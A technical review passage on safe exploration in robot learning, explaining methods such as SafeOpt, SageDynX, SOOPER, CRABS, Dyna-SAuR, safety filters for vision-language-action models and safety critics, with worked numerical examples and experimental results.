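The method also needs a lot of data. The 1,000 rounds took about 32 minutes on a laptop, with 200 simulated paths for each estimate of safety. A physical robot running 1,000 controls 200 times each, at 20 seconds per run, would need 46 days without a break.

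### SafeOpt and the quadrotor

The loop comes from Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for finding the best settings of a machine with few expensive trials. In 2015 Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, which does this while keeping every trial above a safety threshold. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe its rule for permitting a new setting x′ on the basis of a setting x that it already permits:

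ℓ(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

In this formula, ℓ(x) is a pessimistic estimate of the result at x, L is the fastest rate at which results can change between settings, and h is the threshold. Suppose engineers are tuning one gain of a drone's controller, which sets how strongly the drone corrects an error. They require a score of at least 50. At a gain of 1.0, the pessimistic estimate is 80, and the score changes by at most 100 per unit of gain. SafeOpt then permits every gain from 0.7 to 1.3.

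SafeOpt chooses from the permitted settings that might be the best or whose results might show that further settings are safe. It tries the most uncertain of these. Brogat-Motte's algorithm chooses from all permitted controls because it is meant to learn the dynamics rather than find one good setting.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, applied this approach to a four-rotor drone. The original SafeOpt treats low performance as unsafe. But a drone can follow its path accurately and still break another limit, so their version allows several safety constraints separate from performance. The researchers started the algorithm with controller settings they knew were safe. After each flight, it used the measured performance and safety to choose the next settings. They report that it tuned the drone's controller quickly, automatically and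 safely.

Tuning a few gains is much easier than training a neural network. SafeOpt checks a list of candidate settings, which grows quickly as gains are added. With 100 values for each gain, two gains give 10,000 candidates and five give 10 billion. Fiedler and colleagues note that the algorithm is hard to apply to problems with even a moderate number of continuous parameters.

### Exploration without resets

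*Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for robots that cannot return to the same starting point after every trial. As in Koller and colleagues' method, each plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set under every plausible model. The paper adds the requirement that, under at least one plausible model, the plan passes through a state where the dynamics are still uncertain.

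The robot may never reach that state, because the model that predicted it may be wrong. If the robot gets there, it can take the measurement it planned. If it ends up somewhere else, it still learns that the model was wrong at some point along the route.

Suppose the model's prediction for each step is off by at most 1 cm, and any difference in position can grow by up to 20% per step. Without noise, after five steps the drone can be at most

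1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + 1.2³ + 1.2⁴ ≈ 7.4 cm

from its planned position. If it is 10 cm away, the model must have been off by more than 1 cm in at least one step, so the data from this flight will improve it. After ten steps, even an accurate model allows a difference of 26 cm, so a long plan has to aim for a much more uncertain state to guarantee that the robot learns something.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot satisfies its constraints at all times and finishes exploring after a finite number of model updates. Their practical algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as much as the task requires. It compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with the reward that a safe plan can guarantee, and stops exploring once the two are close. After each useful measurement, it replans from the robot's current position. The robot always has a safe way back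 but does not have to take it.

In simulations of a racing car and a drone, with ten random seeds each, SageDynX performed slightly worse than a controller that knew the true dynamics. The gap was about a tenth as large as it was for two alternatives. One alternative never learned from new data. The other explored at random before starting the task, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car.

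The method requires an initial safe set in which the robot can move between any two states under every plausible model. To guarantee near-optimal performance, engineers must also know the dynamics inside that set accurately. These requirements are realistic for a drone hovering in still air, but less so for a robot whose only known safe behaviour is to stand still.

### When the region stops growing

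The cart's limit cannot keep rising. Suppose its brakes achieve 4 m/s² at every speed, which would allow a limit of 2.83 m/s. A test at 2.6 m/s stops after about 85 cm. Allowing for the 7 cm measurement error, the builders can prove a deceleration of at least 3.69 m/s² and raise the limit to 2.72 m/s. The next test raises it to about 2.73 m/s, where it stays because the measured stopping distance plus the possible error is exactly 1 m. If the error is the same in every test, repeating the test does not help, and the builders need a better sensor to raise the limit further.

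Yang and colleagues prove that safe exploration generally ends in an equilibrium of this kind. Their algorithm starts with a list of possible outcomes for every state and action. It repeatedly finds the largest region that is safe whichever of these outcomes occur, then uses data from that region to shorten the list. It removes an outcome if the robot observed a different one, or if the outcome would require the dynamics to change faster than an assumed rate.

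The region never shrinks, and the model's uncertainty never grows. If a round changes neither, the robot has reached the equilibrium, and no further safe trial can help unless engineers learn more about how smooth the dynamics are. With a finite number of states and actions, the robot gets there after a finite number of rounds.

In three simulated tasks, the algorithm expanded the region without violating a constraint. It recovered the whole true safe set in 8 rounds for a mass that slides along a line, about 96% in 10 rounds for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, and only 52% in 14 rounds for a pendulum. Yang and colleagues say the pendulum result may be low because the equilibrium itself is small, or because their program uses a faster approximate method that missed outcomes it could have removed.

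The results depended heavily on what was known at the start. For the sliding mass, the researchers assumed that engineers knew the dynamics exactly near the resting state. The algorithm recovered the whole safe set when this region had a radius of 2 grid units, but stalled at 0.44% of the set when the radius was 1. Uncertainty about the rest of the state space mattered less. With ten times as much uncertainty, the algorithm still recovered the whole set, but took 11 rounds instead of 3. The pendulum was more sensitive to this uncertainty, and a one-third increase reduced the recovered share from 52% to 10%.

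### The smoothness constant

All these methods rely on a smoothness constant, which limits how sharply results can change between similar trials. Engineers have to choose it before the robot collects any data. This creates the same circular problem as setting the limits themselves, because the safety of each trial depends on the constant, and the data that could show its true value come from trials.

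In most of these methods, the constant is an upper bound on a *norm*, a number that measures how large and how variable an unknown function is. This norm, called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, depends on the kernel. In Brogat-Motte's algorithm, with enough runs per control, the safety multiplier is at most 1 plus the norm of the safety function.

The control in the earlier example has a predicted safety of 0.97, an uncertainty of 0.005 and a required level of 0.95. If engineers assume a norm of 2.5, the multiplier is 3.5 and the bound is about 0.953, so the robot is allowed to try the control. With the same data but an assumed norm of 10, the multiplier is 11 and the bound is 0.915, so the robot is not allowed to try it.

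Fiedler and colleagues tested how much a wrong choice matters by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function with three different margins. When they calculated the multiplier from the norm, they allowed a 1% probability of error.

| How they set the margin | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Multiplier calculated from a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |
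| Multiplier calculated from the true norm | 0 |

These counts come from a single function, and others might give very different results. In a separate test with 100 random functions, a multiplier of 2 gave invalid bounds in 27% of datasets on average, but this share varied widely between functions.

Fixed multipliers are common in practice. Fiedler and colleagues say that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a rule of thumb instead of a valid bound. In one of their examples, another 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 to tune controllers. These results show that a rule of thumb can work, but the theoretical guarantee does not cover such experiments.

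When engineers lack better information, Brogat-Motte and colleagues recommend choosing a constant that is certainly large enough. They expect this to keep the robot safe but slow its exploration. Fiedler and colleagues object that too large a bound on the norm can stop exploration entirely. They add that nobody knows how to derive such a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge, so engineers cannot tell which values are cautious.

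The sliding mass example shows how narrow the useful range of assumed values can be. Yang and colleagues use a simpler constant, the largest ratio of the change in the next state to the change in the state and action that produced it. Its true value was 1.73. With an assumed value of 1.90, about 10% too high, the algorithm still recovered the whole safe set. With 2.00, about 16% too high, it recovered only 1.08% of the set. The drop was probably so sudden partly because the simulation used a grid of whole numbers, so distances between states could take only certain values.

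Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value for the constant and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable solution, but never below the true value. This is risky on a real robot because a larger permitted region looks like progress even when the constant is already too low. Engineers should have separate evidence for each reduction.

### Can data supply the constant?

Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the norm with quantities that engineers can interpret. Their algorithm, LoSBO, permits a new setting if

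measured result − E − L × (distance to the new setting) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. In the drone example, with a measured score of 80 and an error of at most 5, LoSBO permits gains from 0.75 to 1.25. If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, not just likely to be. The statistical model affects only which permitted setting the drone tries next, so engineers can adjust it freely.

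An engineer may be able to derive L from the physics of the machine, but can hardly do so for the norm. L is still an assumption, though. If the score can change by 200 per unit of gain instead of the assumed 100, LoSBO would still permit a gain of 1.25, where the score could be as low as 25. When failures are unacceptable, Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L during the run, because the trials needed for the estimate must already be safe.

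Other researchers estimate the norm itself. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from the data the algorithm collects. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues add statistical guarantees for the estimate and prove that the resulting algorithm is safe. They used it to tune learned policies in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, and report better performance and safety than with earlier methods.

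This is an improvement because nobody has to guess the number any more. But *PACSBO* still assumes that the unknown function belongs to the family of functions that the kernel describes, and engineers choose the kernel before the first trial. Data also can't put an upper limit on how fast the function changes. If two similar settings give very different results, the function must change at least that fast between them, but even if all the results so far are similar, it could still change abruptly at settings the robot has not tried.

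Offline data can help for the same reason they help with the first safe region. Yang and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly samples pairs of records, finds the steepest change in each sample, and uses the distribution of these values to estimate the true maximum. The method can work well if the records include the conditions in which behaviour changes fastest. For the cart, the fastest change might occur at the speed where the tyres begin to slip, which careful drivers would have avoided.

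*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that depend on a numerical bound on the norm. Estimating the norm only partly answers this objection. The loop is still useful because one constant is easier to justify than a complete model of the dynamics. But engineers need evidence from outside the loop to support that constant, and anyone who approves a new stage should check that evidence as well as the trial results.

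### Safe regions that gradual growth cannot reach

Even with a correct constant, the loop cannot cross an unsafe region to reach a safe one on the other side. Suppose a drone has to fly past a patch of dangerous turbulence and can adjust only how far left or right it flies. It can pass safely on either side, but every path in between crosses the patch. If its first safe flight passes on the left, the loop will widen the permitted paths on that side until they reach the turbulence, and then stop.

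Under SafeOpt's rule, every setting between a tested setting and a newly permitted one passes the same check, because it is closer to the tested setting than the new one is. If L is correct, all these settings are safe, so no unsafe region lies between the two.

Prajapat and colleagues similarly limit their guarantee to policies that engineers could reach from the initial safe ones through a continuous series of safe policies. Yang and colleagues say that their theory allows the region to grow by adding a separate part, but that in practice it grows outward from its boundary.

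Engineers can sometimes provide a second safe start on the other side of the patch. Brogat-Motte and colleagues allow any number of initial safe controls, so a skilled pilot could fly the drone past the patch on the right and add that flight to the starting set. A simulator or old flight records could supply the second path instead, if engineers have good reason to trust them.

Another option is to give the robot more settings to vary. If the drone can also change its height, it may be able to move gradually from the left-hand path to the right-hand one by flying over the turbulence that separates the two safe regions at its original height. But more settings make the search larger, and SafeOpt already works poorly with more than a few.

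Raising the tolerated risk may also close the gap. In Brogat-Motte's simulation, looser thresholds let the vehicle try a wider range of controls, but only by allowing trials that were too risky under the stricter threshold. The added risk may be acceptable for a cheap drone in an empty hall, but not for one flying near people.

With a backup controller, a robot could try a setting beyond the gap without needing a second safe starting point. If the trial started to go wrong, the robot could abandon it, provided that the backup took over while recovery was still possible. Fiedler and colleagues mention a 2021 variant of SafeOpt that can use a backup controller during a trial.

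## Training a policy with a fallback ready to take over

SafeOpt can check a list of candidate settings because it tunes only a few numbers. A neural-network policy has thousands or millions of adjustable weights. With 100 candidate values for each of just 1,000 weights, the list would have 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries, so nobody can write down which policies are permitted.

Engineers can instead use a safety filter, which checks each action and switches to a fallback if the action fails. As data make the filter's predictions more certain, it allows more actions, without anyone having to specify the limits.

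### SOOPER's running account of cost

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm of this kind called SOOPER. It keeps the total *cost* that a robot is expected to run up during a trial within a fixed budget. For the paper's small race car, hitting an obstacle adds more cost the faster the car is moving.

Engineers first supply a cautious fallback, called the *prior policy*, trained in a simulator or on offline data. It may be slow, but it must stay within the budget under every version of the dynamics the engineers consider plausible.

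SOOPER also learns a *world model*, which predicts the next state, the reward and the cost of each action. The model is a group of neural networks trained on the same task. Where their predictions differ, SOOPER treats the outcome as uncertain.

During a real trial, the software keeps a running account of the cost so far. Before each action, it estimates what the rest of the trial would cost if the robot took the learner's proposed action once and then followed the prior policy. It adds a penalty for uncertainty at every predicted step, which makes the estimate pessimistic. The learner may act if

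cost spent + γᵗ × pessimistic future cost < budget.

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which gives later costs less weight, and t is the number of steps so far. If the condition fails, the prior policy acts.

Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has used 4, and the discount γᵗ is 0.8 (its value after about 22 steps when γ = 0.99). If the pessimistic future cost is 6, the total is 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.8, so the learner acts. If the future cost is 8, the total is 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 10.4, so the fallback acts. The switch happens at a future cost of 7.5.

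An estimate of 8 might consist of a predicted cost of 5 and an uncertainty penalty of 3. If later trials reduce the penalty to 1, the estimate falls to 6, and the learner may take an action that the software previously blocked, even though the budget hasn't changed.

SAILR, which Wagener and colleagues published in 2021, uses an older rule called *advantage-based intervention* that ignores how much of the budget is left. It compares the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the backup with the cost of following the backup immediately, and intervenes if the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose these costs are 6.5 and 5 and the threshold is 1. SAILR would block the action, but SOOPER would allow it in the example above because 4 + 0.8 × 6.5 = 9.2, which is within the budget. Under SOOPER, a robot that has spent little of its budget can therefore enter states that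 its cautious prior policy would avoid.

### Practice that ends where the fallback would step in

The learner also practises in the world model, where crashes do no damage. Each simulated trial ends where the prior policy would take over in reality. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would get from there.

Suppose the race car is heading for a gap between two tyres, and the prior policy would earn at least 30 more points after taking over. If a wider turn earns 45 points without triggering the switch, the learner will learn to prefer the wider turn. If the best such route earns only 20, the learner earns more by letting the prior policy take over. Because the learner can compare these points directly, nobody has to choose an arbitrary penalty for using the fallback.

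When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the learner got no signal that it was triggering the fallback, and its costs stayed high in two simulated tasks. With the endings, it used the fallback less as training went on.

SOOPER also adds a bonus to the reward for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so it explores while looking for a good policy. Many earlier methods explore first, without regard to the task, and only then look for a good policy, so the robot may perform badly for a long time. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's total regret over N trials grows more slowly than N if the dynamics are smooth enough.

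### What SOOPER assumes and what it achieved

The safety proof needs four main assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change at a limited rate, and engineers know the limits.
- Engineers know an upper bound on the norm of the dynamics.
- The prior policy meets the cost limit under every model in the initial plausible set, and from any state its expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

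The proof also assumes that the world model's uncertainty range contains the true dynamics. The bound on the norm is the same kind of assumption that Fiedler and colleagues criticized in SafeOpt. The experiments used neural networks whose uncertainty ranges are not guaranteed to contain the true dynamics, so the proof does not strictly cover them.

The guarantee also limits only the expected cost, so it allows an occasional severe violation. That may be acceptable for a toy car that bumps into tyres, but not for a robot arm near someone's head. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets and limits on particular states for future work.

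In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained each prior policy under slightly wrong dynamics, then let the learner continue under the correct ones. They repeated each experiment five times and usually estimated costs from batches of 128 trials. In every task, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the limit. Its average cost also stayed within the budget when the researchers added random errors of up to a quarter of the maximum command, although the prior policies had trained without them.

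In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car choosing 60 actions a second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior policy was trained in a physics simulator. By the end of training, across five runs, the car earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. In another five runs, the researchers trained the prior policy on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, about ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved while staying within its limit.

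The choice of fallback affected how fast the robot learned. In one simulated test, the researchers halved the size of a target the robot had to reach. They used either a policy trained on the larger target or a hand-built braking controller as the fallback. Both kept the cost within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly with the braking controller. When the robot started from scratch instead of from the earlier policy, it did not master the task within 200 trials with either fallback.

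### Google's walking robots

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Google trained a real four-legged robot with a simpler switching rule. They paired a learner with a recovery policy trained to regain stability as quickly as possible. The recovery policy took over whenever the robot's body was too low or tilted too far. In these states, called the *safety trigger set*, the robot was close to falling but could still recover.

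Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, explains how the team chose this set. They began with a theory of where a robot can place its feet and still regain its balance. They then adjusted the set, which required separate trials with the real robot following a random policy.

If the learner regained control as soon as the robot left the trigger set, it could push the robot straight back in. The software therefore used an approximate physics model to predict the robot's next few steps under the learner's control, and returned control only if the robot would stay outside the trigger set throughout. The team also subtracted a penalty from the reward at every step in which the recovery policy acted.

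The robot learned three skills over 115 minutes of hardware time and fell four times. All four falls happened while it was learning to balance on two diagonally opposite legs, a skill it had already practised in simulation. It learned the other two skills, an energy-efficient walk and a "catwalk" with its left and right feet close together, from scratch without falling. Its energy efficiency improved by 34%. In the catwalk, it reduced the distance between its left and right feet by about 41%, to 9 cm.

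Use of the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost zero for the efficient walk, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% for two-legged balance. The robot still improved at the balance task, managing up to four jumps in a row instead of one, but the recovery policy was in control most of the time. The few falls in this task are therefore better evidence about the recovery policy than about the learner.

SafeExplorer's simulated robots fell thousands of times with a similar division of labour. The Google robot had several advantages. Its neural network set only step timing and foot placement, while a conventional controller calculated the motor forces. The team had also adapted the trigger set to this robot. In simulation, their method resulted in 48.6% fewer falls on average than the methods they compared it with.

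### Starting from a policy that does almost nothing

SOOPER begins with a prior policy that can already do part of the task. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) asked whether a robot could learn safely starting from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, with no model of the dynamics and no offline data. For the braking cart, such a policy might just keep the cart parked.

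Their algorithm, CRABS, learns a function h that defines the certified region as the states where h(s) ≥ 0. Luo and Ma chose a formula for h that always puts the starting state inside this region and every unsafe state outside it. The region must also be forward invariant, meaning that the current policy never leaves it once inside, for every outcome that the learned model allows. To achieve this, the algorithm searches the region for states from which the policy might leave, and changes h to remove them.

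CRABS then adds noise to the certified policy to sample a variety of actions, and takes one only if the next state is sure to remain inside the certified region. If none of the sampled actions qualifies, it uses the certified policy's own action. It then improves the model with the new data, searches for a larger certified region, improves the policy within that region, and repeats the process.

In simulations with two to four state variables, CRABS had no safety violations during training. Earlier methods had hundreds before earning a decent reward, and even on a simple pendulum they had at least 80 unsafe trials. Those methods learn what is dangerous from unsafe trials, whereas CRABS predicts it from its model. However, Luo and Ma give no formal guarantee for the whole algorithm, because the search for weak points may miss some and the neural network's uncertainty estimates may be wrong.

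### A better model permits more

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to a walking robot with 17 state variables. Its algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, requires a definition of failure and some initial data from the robot, but not a safe starting policy.

Dyna-SAuR trains a model on these data and then trains a safety filter entirely inside the model. The filter receives a reward for each step that avoids both failure states and regions where the model is too uncertain. The learner then practises on the robot, with its actions passing through the filter. The new data reduce the model's uncertainty, so in the next round the filter can permit states it previously had to avoid.

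The filter is a neural network that sets the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. For a cart with a motor force between −1 and 1, its output is a single number, u. If u is 0.25, the cart may use any force of −0.5 or more. If u is 0.75, it must push to the right with a force of at least 0.5. A negative u restricts the cart in the other direction. During training, a small penalty on the size of u discourages unnecessary restrictions. Without this penalty, the filter still prevented most failures, but the cart performed worse.

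Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run in ten simulated runs of a task in which a cart had to move to a target while balancing a pole. It earned more reward than the other two safe-learning methods on this task and matched the better of them on the walking robot. In both tasks, every other method tested had at least 100 times as many failures during training.

The walking robot's permitted region grew less clearly than the cart's, and the robot's performance soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that their method does not yet expand the region efficiently when there are many state variables. A method that ignored safety earned more reward in both tasks, perhaps because some of the most rewarding movements break the limits.

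### When filtering leaves the best safe policy within reach

Filters are often thought to harm performance. They forbid some safe actions, and they can leave a robot stuck, as in Koller and colleagues' example, or make it jerk back and forth.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that, under the right conditions, filtering does not lower the performance that the robot can eventually reach. The main conditions are:

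- The filter is perfect. It blocks every action that could take the robot out of its largest possible safe set, and leaves all other actions unchanged.
- Every trial starts inside that set.
- The dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm would find the best policy in an ordinary problem of this kind.
- The robot keeps using the same filter after training.

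In this argument, the filter is part of the robot's surroundings. A perfect filter never alters a safe policy's actions, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner. Every filtered policy is also safe, so none can earn more reward than the best safe policy. The highest reward with the filter therefore equals the highest reward that any safe policy could earn.

The first condition is very hard to meet when a robot's dynamics are uncertain. If the braking cart's filter assumes the weakest plausible brakes and the real ones are stronger, the learner can find the best policy below the filter's speed cap, but not the best safe policy. To make the filter perfect, engineers would need the knowledge that the trials are meant to provide.

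The theorem therefore shows that a filter reduces final performance only where it is wrong or too strict. A cautious early filter may still reduce performance, but engineers can recover the loss by improving the filter. Loosening it also changes the problem the policy has been learning to solve, so the policy needs further training. Dyna-SAuR deals with this by retraining the policy from scratch in every round.

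Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could then come to a stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a learned estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the final reward of the unfiltered ones. In one task, which rewarded driving fast around a circle near a wall, the car with the first filter learned much faster, probably because it spent less time hitting the wall. To prevent violations, the first filter needs accurate predictions, which are much easier to get for a simulated car than for a real one.

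### Learning with the filter in place

Three studies from autumn 2026 show that adding a filter only after training can work badly.

In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game, in which each robot tries to cross the other's line. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. They trained a filter first, then trained the players with it in place. These players won 76.5% of their simulated games and stayed safe in 90% of them.

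The researchers then gave the same filter to players that had trained without it. The share of safe games rose by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed far below 76.5%. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four player types, in one case from 68% to 46%. Wu and colleagues explain that the filter kept interrupting these players because they kept proposing unsafe actions.

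They also tested the robots against a human opponent, with ten attacks and ten defences for each method. The robot trained with the filter scored in seven attacks, compared with five for the best alternative, and stopped the human in seven defences, compared with six. With results this close, ten trials are too few to show which method is better.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training a policy with the filter correcting its actions. The filter is a neural network meant to change each action as little as possible while keeping predicted harm acceptable. The policy receives only the ordinary task reward, but it learns from the results of the corrected actions. In a simulated driving task, it averaged a return of 19.2 with no violations. When the policy trained without the corrections, the return fell to 9.0 and 1.6% of trials were unsafe.

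In another simulation, a humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk without entering areas that represented people. With a filter, it succeeded in all but about two of 4,096 trials (99.95%) and kept 97% of the unfiltered policy's return. The unfiltered robot entered a protected area in almost 20% of its trials. A simpler filter based on a reduced model of the robot kept 99.71% of trials safe, with almost the same return.

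Zhang and colleagues also studied situations where no action is safe. They pushed the simulated robot at the start of each trial, sometimes so hard that it could not avoid falling or entering a protected area. The filter then chose the action with the least predicted harm, and the robot learned to fall away from people. It stayed out of the protected areas in 85% of trials, compared with 22% without a filter. A physical humanoid showed the same behaviour in demonstrations, but the researchers did not measure how often it succeeded.

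FAITH's filter learns partly from unsafe trials, so the method does not offer a way to learn safely on a new robot. In the driving task, however, a second policy that trained with the finished filter from the start did almost as well, with a return of 18.5 and no violations. Engineers could therefore train the filter in simulation and keep it fixed while the policy learns on the robot, if the filter also works there.

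### When a filter takes a robot beyond its demonstrations

Training through a filter is harder for *vision-language-action models*, robot foundation models that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. They usually learn by copying demonstrations, so they get no reward to teach them to adapt to the filter's corrections. If a filter steers the arm around a box, the arm may end up in a position that none of the demonstrations covered, and the model may be unable to continue the task.

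*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a real robot arm, using the filter from VLSA. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every trial. The researchers trained each version of the model π0.5 on 200 demonstrations per task and ran 20 trials of each task.

| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge task completed without collision | Drawer task completed without collision |
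|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths, with filter | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths without obstacles, with filter | 65% | 75% |
| Several ways around an obstacle, with filter | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the model completed the sponge task in 30% of trials and the drawer task in 45%, but it hit the obstacle every time. The filter prevented all collisions, but the model then completed each task only once in 20 trials. With the filter and direct-path demonstrations, a second model, GR00T N1.5, completed both tasks in 40% of trials. It also improved with more varied demonstrations.

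Tölle and colleagues found little change in success when they added a safety layer to a similar model. The size of the corrections may explain why their result differs from that of Huang and colleagues, whose arm had to leave its usual path in every trial. An engineer who tests a filter only on small corrections could miss the problem.

The results with varied paths are useful because nobody had to know where the obstacle would be. Demonstrators followed curved routes or kept to the left or right of the direct path. Even when Huang and colleagues cut the extra demonstrations for the sponge task from 150 to 50, both kinds of varied demonstrations led to safe success in at least half the trials.

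### Depending on the filter

A policy trained through a filter may come to depend on it. In Oh and colleagues' theory, a learner loses nothing by proposing a dangerous action that the filter will replace, so a policy that is optimal with the filter can be dangerous without it. The theorem therefore requires the robot to keep the filter after training.

SOOPER's early endings and the Google team's penalty both encourage the learner to avoid needing the fallback. But a large penalty may also make the robot avoid useful states near the limit, even when the fallback would handle them well. Yang notes that the design of this reward can affect learning.

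Varied demonstrations reduced dependence on the filter but did not remove it. When Huang and colleagues switched off the filter for the sponge task, the model trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of trials with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. The model trained to go around obstacles did worse, at 65% and 35%. With the filter on, neither model had a collision. Engineers therefore have little reason to remove a filter just because a policy performs well with it.

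## Collecting failure data where failure is cheap

Many learned safety filters need examples of failure, which records of careful operation rarely contain. Engineers can let a robot fail in a first stage where failure does little harm, train a model of danger on the results, and use that model to protect the robot during the real task. FAITH's filter is a recent example, but several of the basic methods date from 2020.

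### Places where a robot can afford to fail

In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues suggest collecting failure data in simulation, with a slow-moving robot, with a person present, or from records of incidents such as car accidents. Engineers can also stage failures, for example by steering an arm into a foam block.

| Setting | Why failure costs little | Dangers it can miss |
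|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing physical breaks | Effects that the simulator models badly, such as contact or overheating brakes |
| Slow motion | At half the speed, an impact has a quarter of the energy | Dangers that appear only at speed |
| Padded or supervised workspace | Padding absorbs the impact, or a person stops the robot | Objects and people found only in the real workplace |
| Records of past incidents | The harm has already happened | Near misses that nobody reported, and anything specific to the new robot |
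| Staged failures | Engineers choose the time, place and severity | Failures that nobody thought of staging |

Slow trials can be misleading about the dangers of faster motion. If the braking cart practises only at 1 m/s, its data will show no collisions when it brakes 50 cm from the wall. At 2 m/s, it may need 1 m to stop, so braking at the same distance could cause a crash. An engineer who knows the formula for stopping distance can work this out, but a neural network trained on the slow trials may not extrapolate correctly. With a padded wall, the cart could practise at 2 m/s.

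### How a safety critic learns

A *safety critic* is a learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later. Each training record contains a state, the action the robot took, the next state, and a label c, which is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise. People or sensors only have to recognize a failure, such as a robot lying on the floor, once it has happened, which is much easier than listing every state that leads to a fall.

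The label gives no warning before the failure, so training has to pass the warning back to earlier actions. Srinivasan and colleagues do this with the equation

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)].

Q(s, a) is the estimated risk of taking action a in state s. The next state and action are s′ and a′, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The risk is 1 in a failure state; in any other state, it is γ times the average risk at the next step. The software blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

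In one simulated task, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used a γ of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. Suppose an arm with these settings slides a cup towards the edge of a table, and the critic gives the movement a risk of 0.1. The cup does not fall, but the critic gives the arm's next movement a risk of 0.5. The target for the first movement is then

0 + (1 − 0) × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

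Training moves the estimate towards this target. If one update closes half the gap, the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and the software still permits the movement. A second update with the same target raises the estimate to 0.325, and the software blocks the movement.

Q discounts future failures, so it is not an ordinary probability. If failure is certain in k steps, the risk is γᵏ. With γ at 0.8, the risk is 0.33 five steps before the failure and 0.26 six steps before it, so a threshold of 0.3 gives at most five steps' warning.

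That would be too late for the cart. At 3 m/s with the weakest brakes, it can no longer stop once it is less than 2.25 m from the wall, but if it brakes fully, the collision may come almost 1.5 s later. With a new action every 0.1 s, that is about 15 steps. The critic's value would be only 0.04 with a γ of 0.8, but 0.46 with a γ of 0.95. Engineers therefore have to match γ to the time the robot needs to recover. However, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ is too high, high risk values spread over so many states that the critic can hardly distinguish safe ones from unsafe ones.

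### Practising an easier task first

The risk of an action also depends on what the robot does next. If the training data include random movements from the start of learning, a safe action can look dangerous because a dangerous one often followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train their critic on trials in which the critic is already filtering the robot's actions. During this first stage, their software selects more often the actions whose risk is just below the threshold, so that the critic gets plenty of data near the boundary.

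In the second stage, the robot faces a new task. The software samples several actions from the policy, discards those above the risk threshold and chooses among the rest. If none qualifies, it takes the least risky one. Srinivasan and colleagues set γ and the threshold during the first stage because experimenting with them on the real task would be unsafe.

They tested this method, SQRL, only in simulation. A four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then had to reach 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and about three times as often without the critic. A robot hand with 24 joints dropped a cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but an unprotected learner became better at turning the cube.

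The threshold also changed how much risk the robot took. In a navigation task, the shortest route crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits. The robot crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2 but took a longer route with a threshold of 0.05.

SQRL's safety proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the first stage covers every state and action the robot will meet in the second. It also assumes that from any non-failure state, some action can lead to another non-failure state. This last assumption does not hold for the cart, because just before a fast collision no action can keep it off the wall.

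### Recovery RL's separate recovery policy

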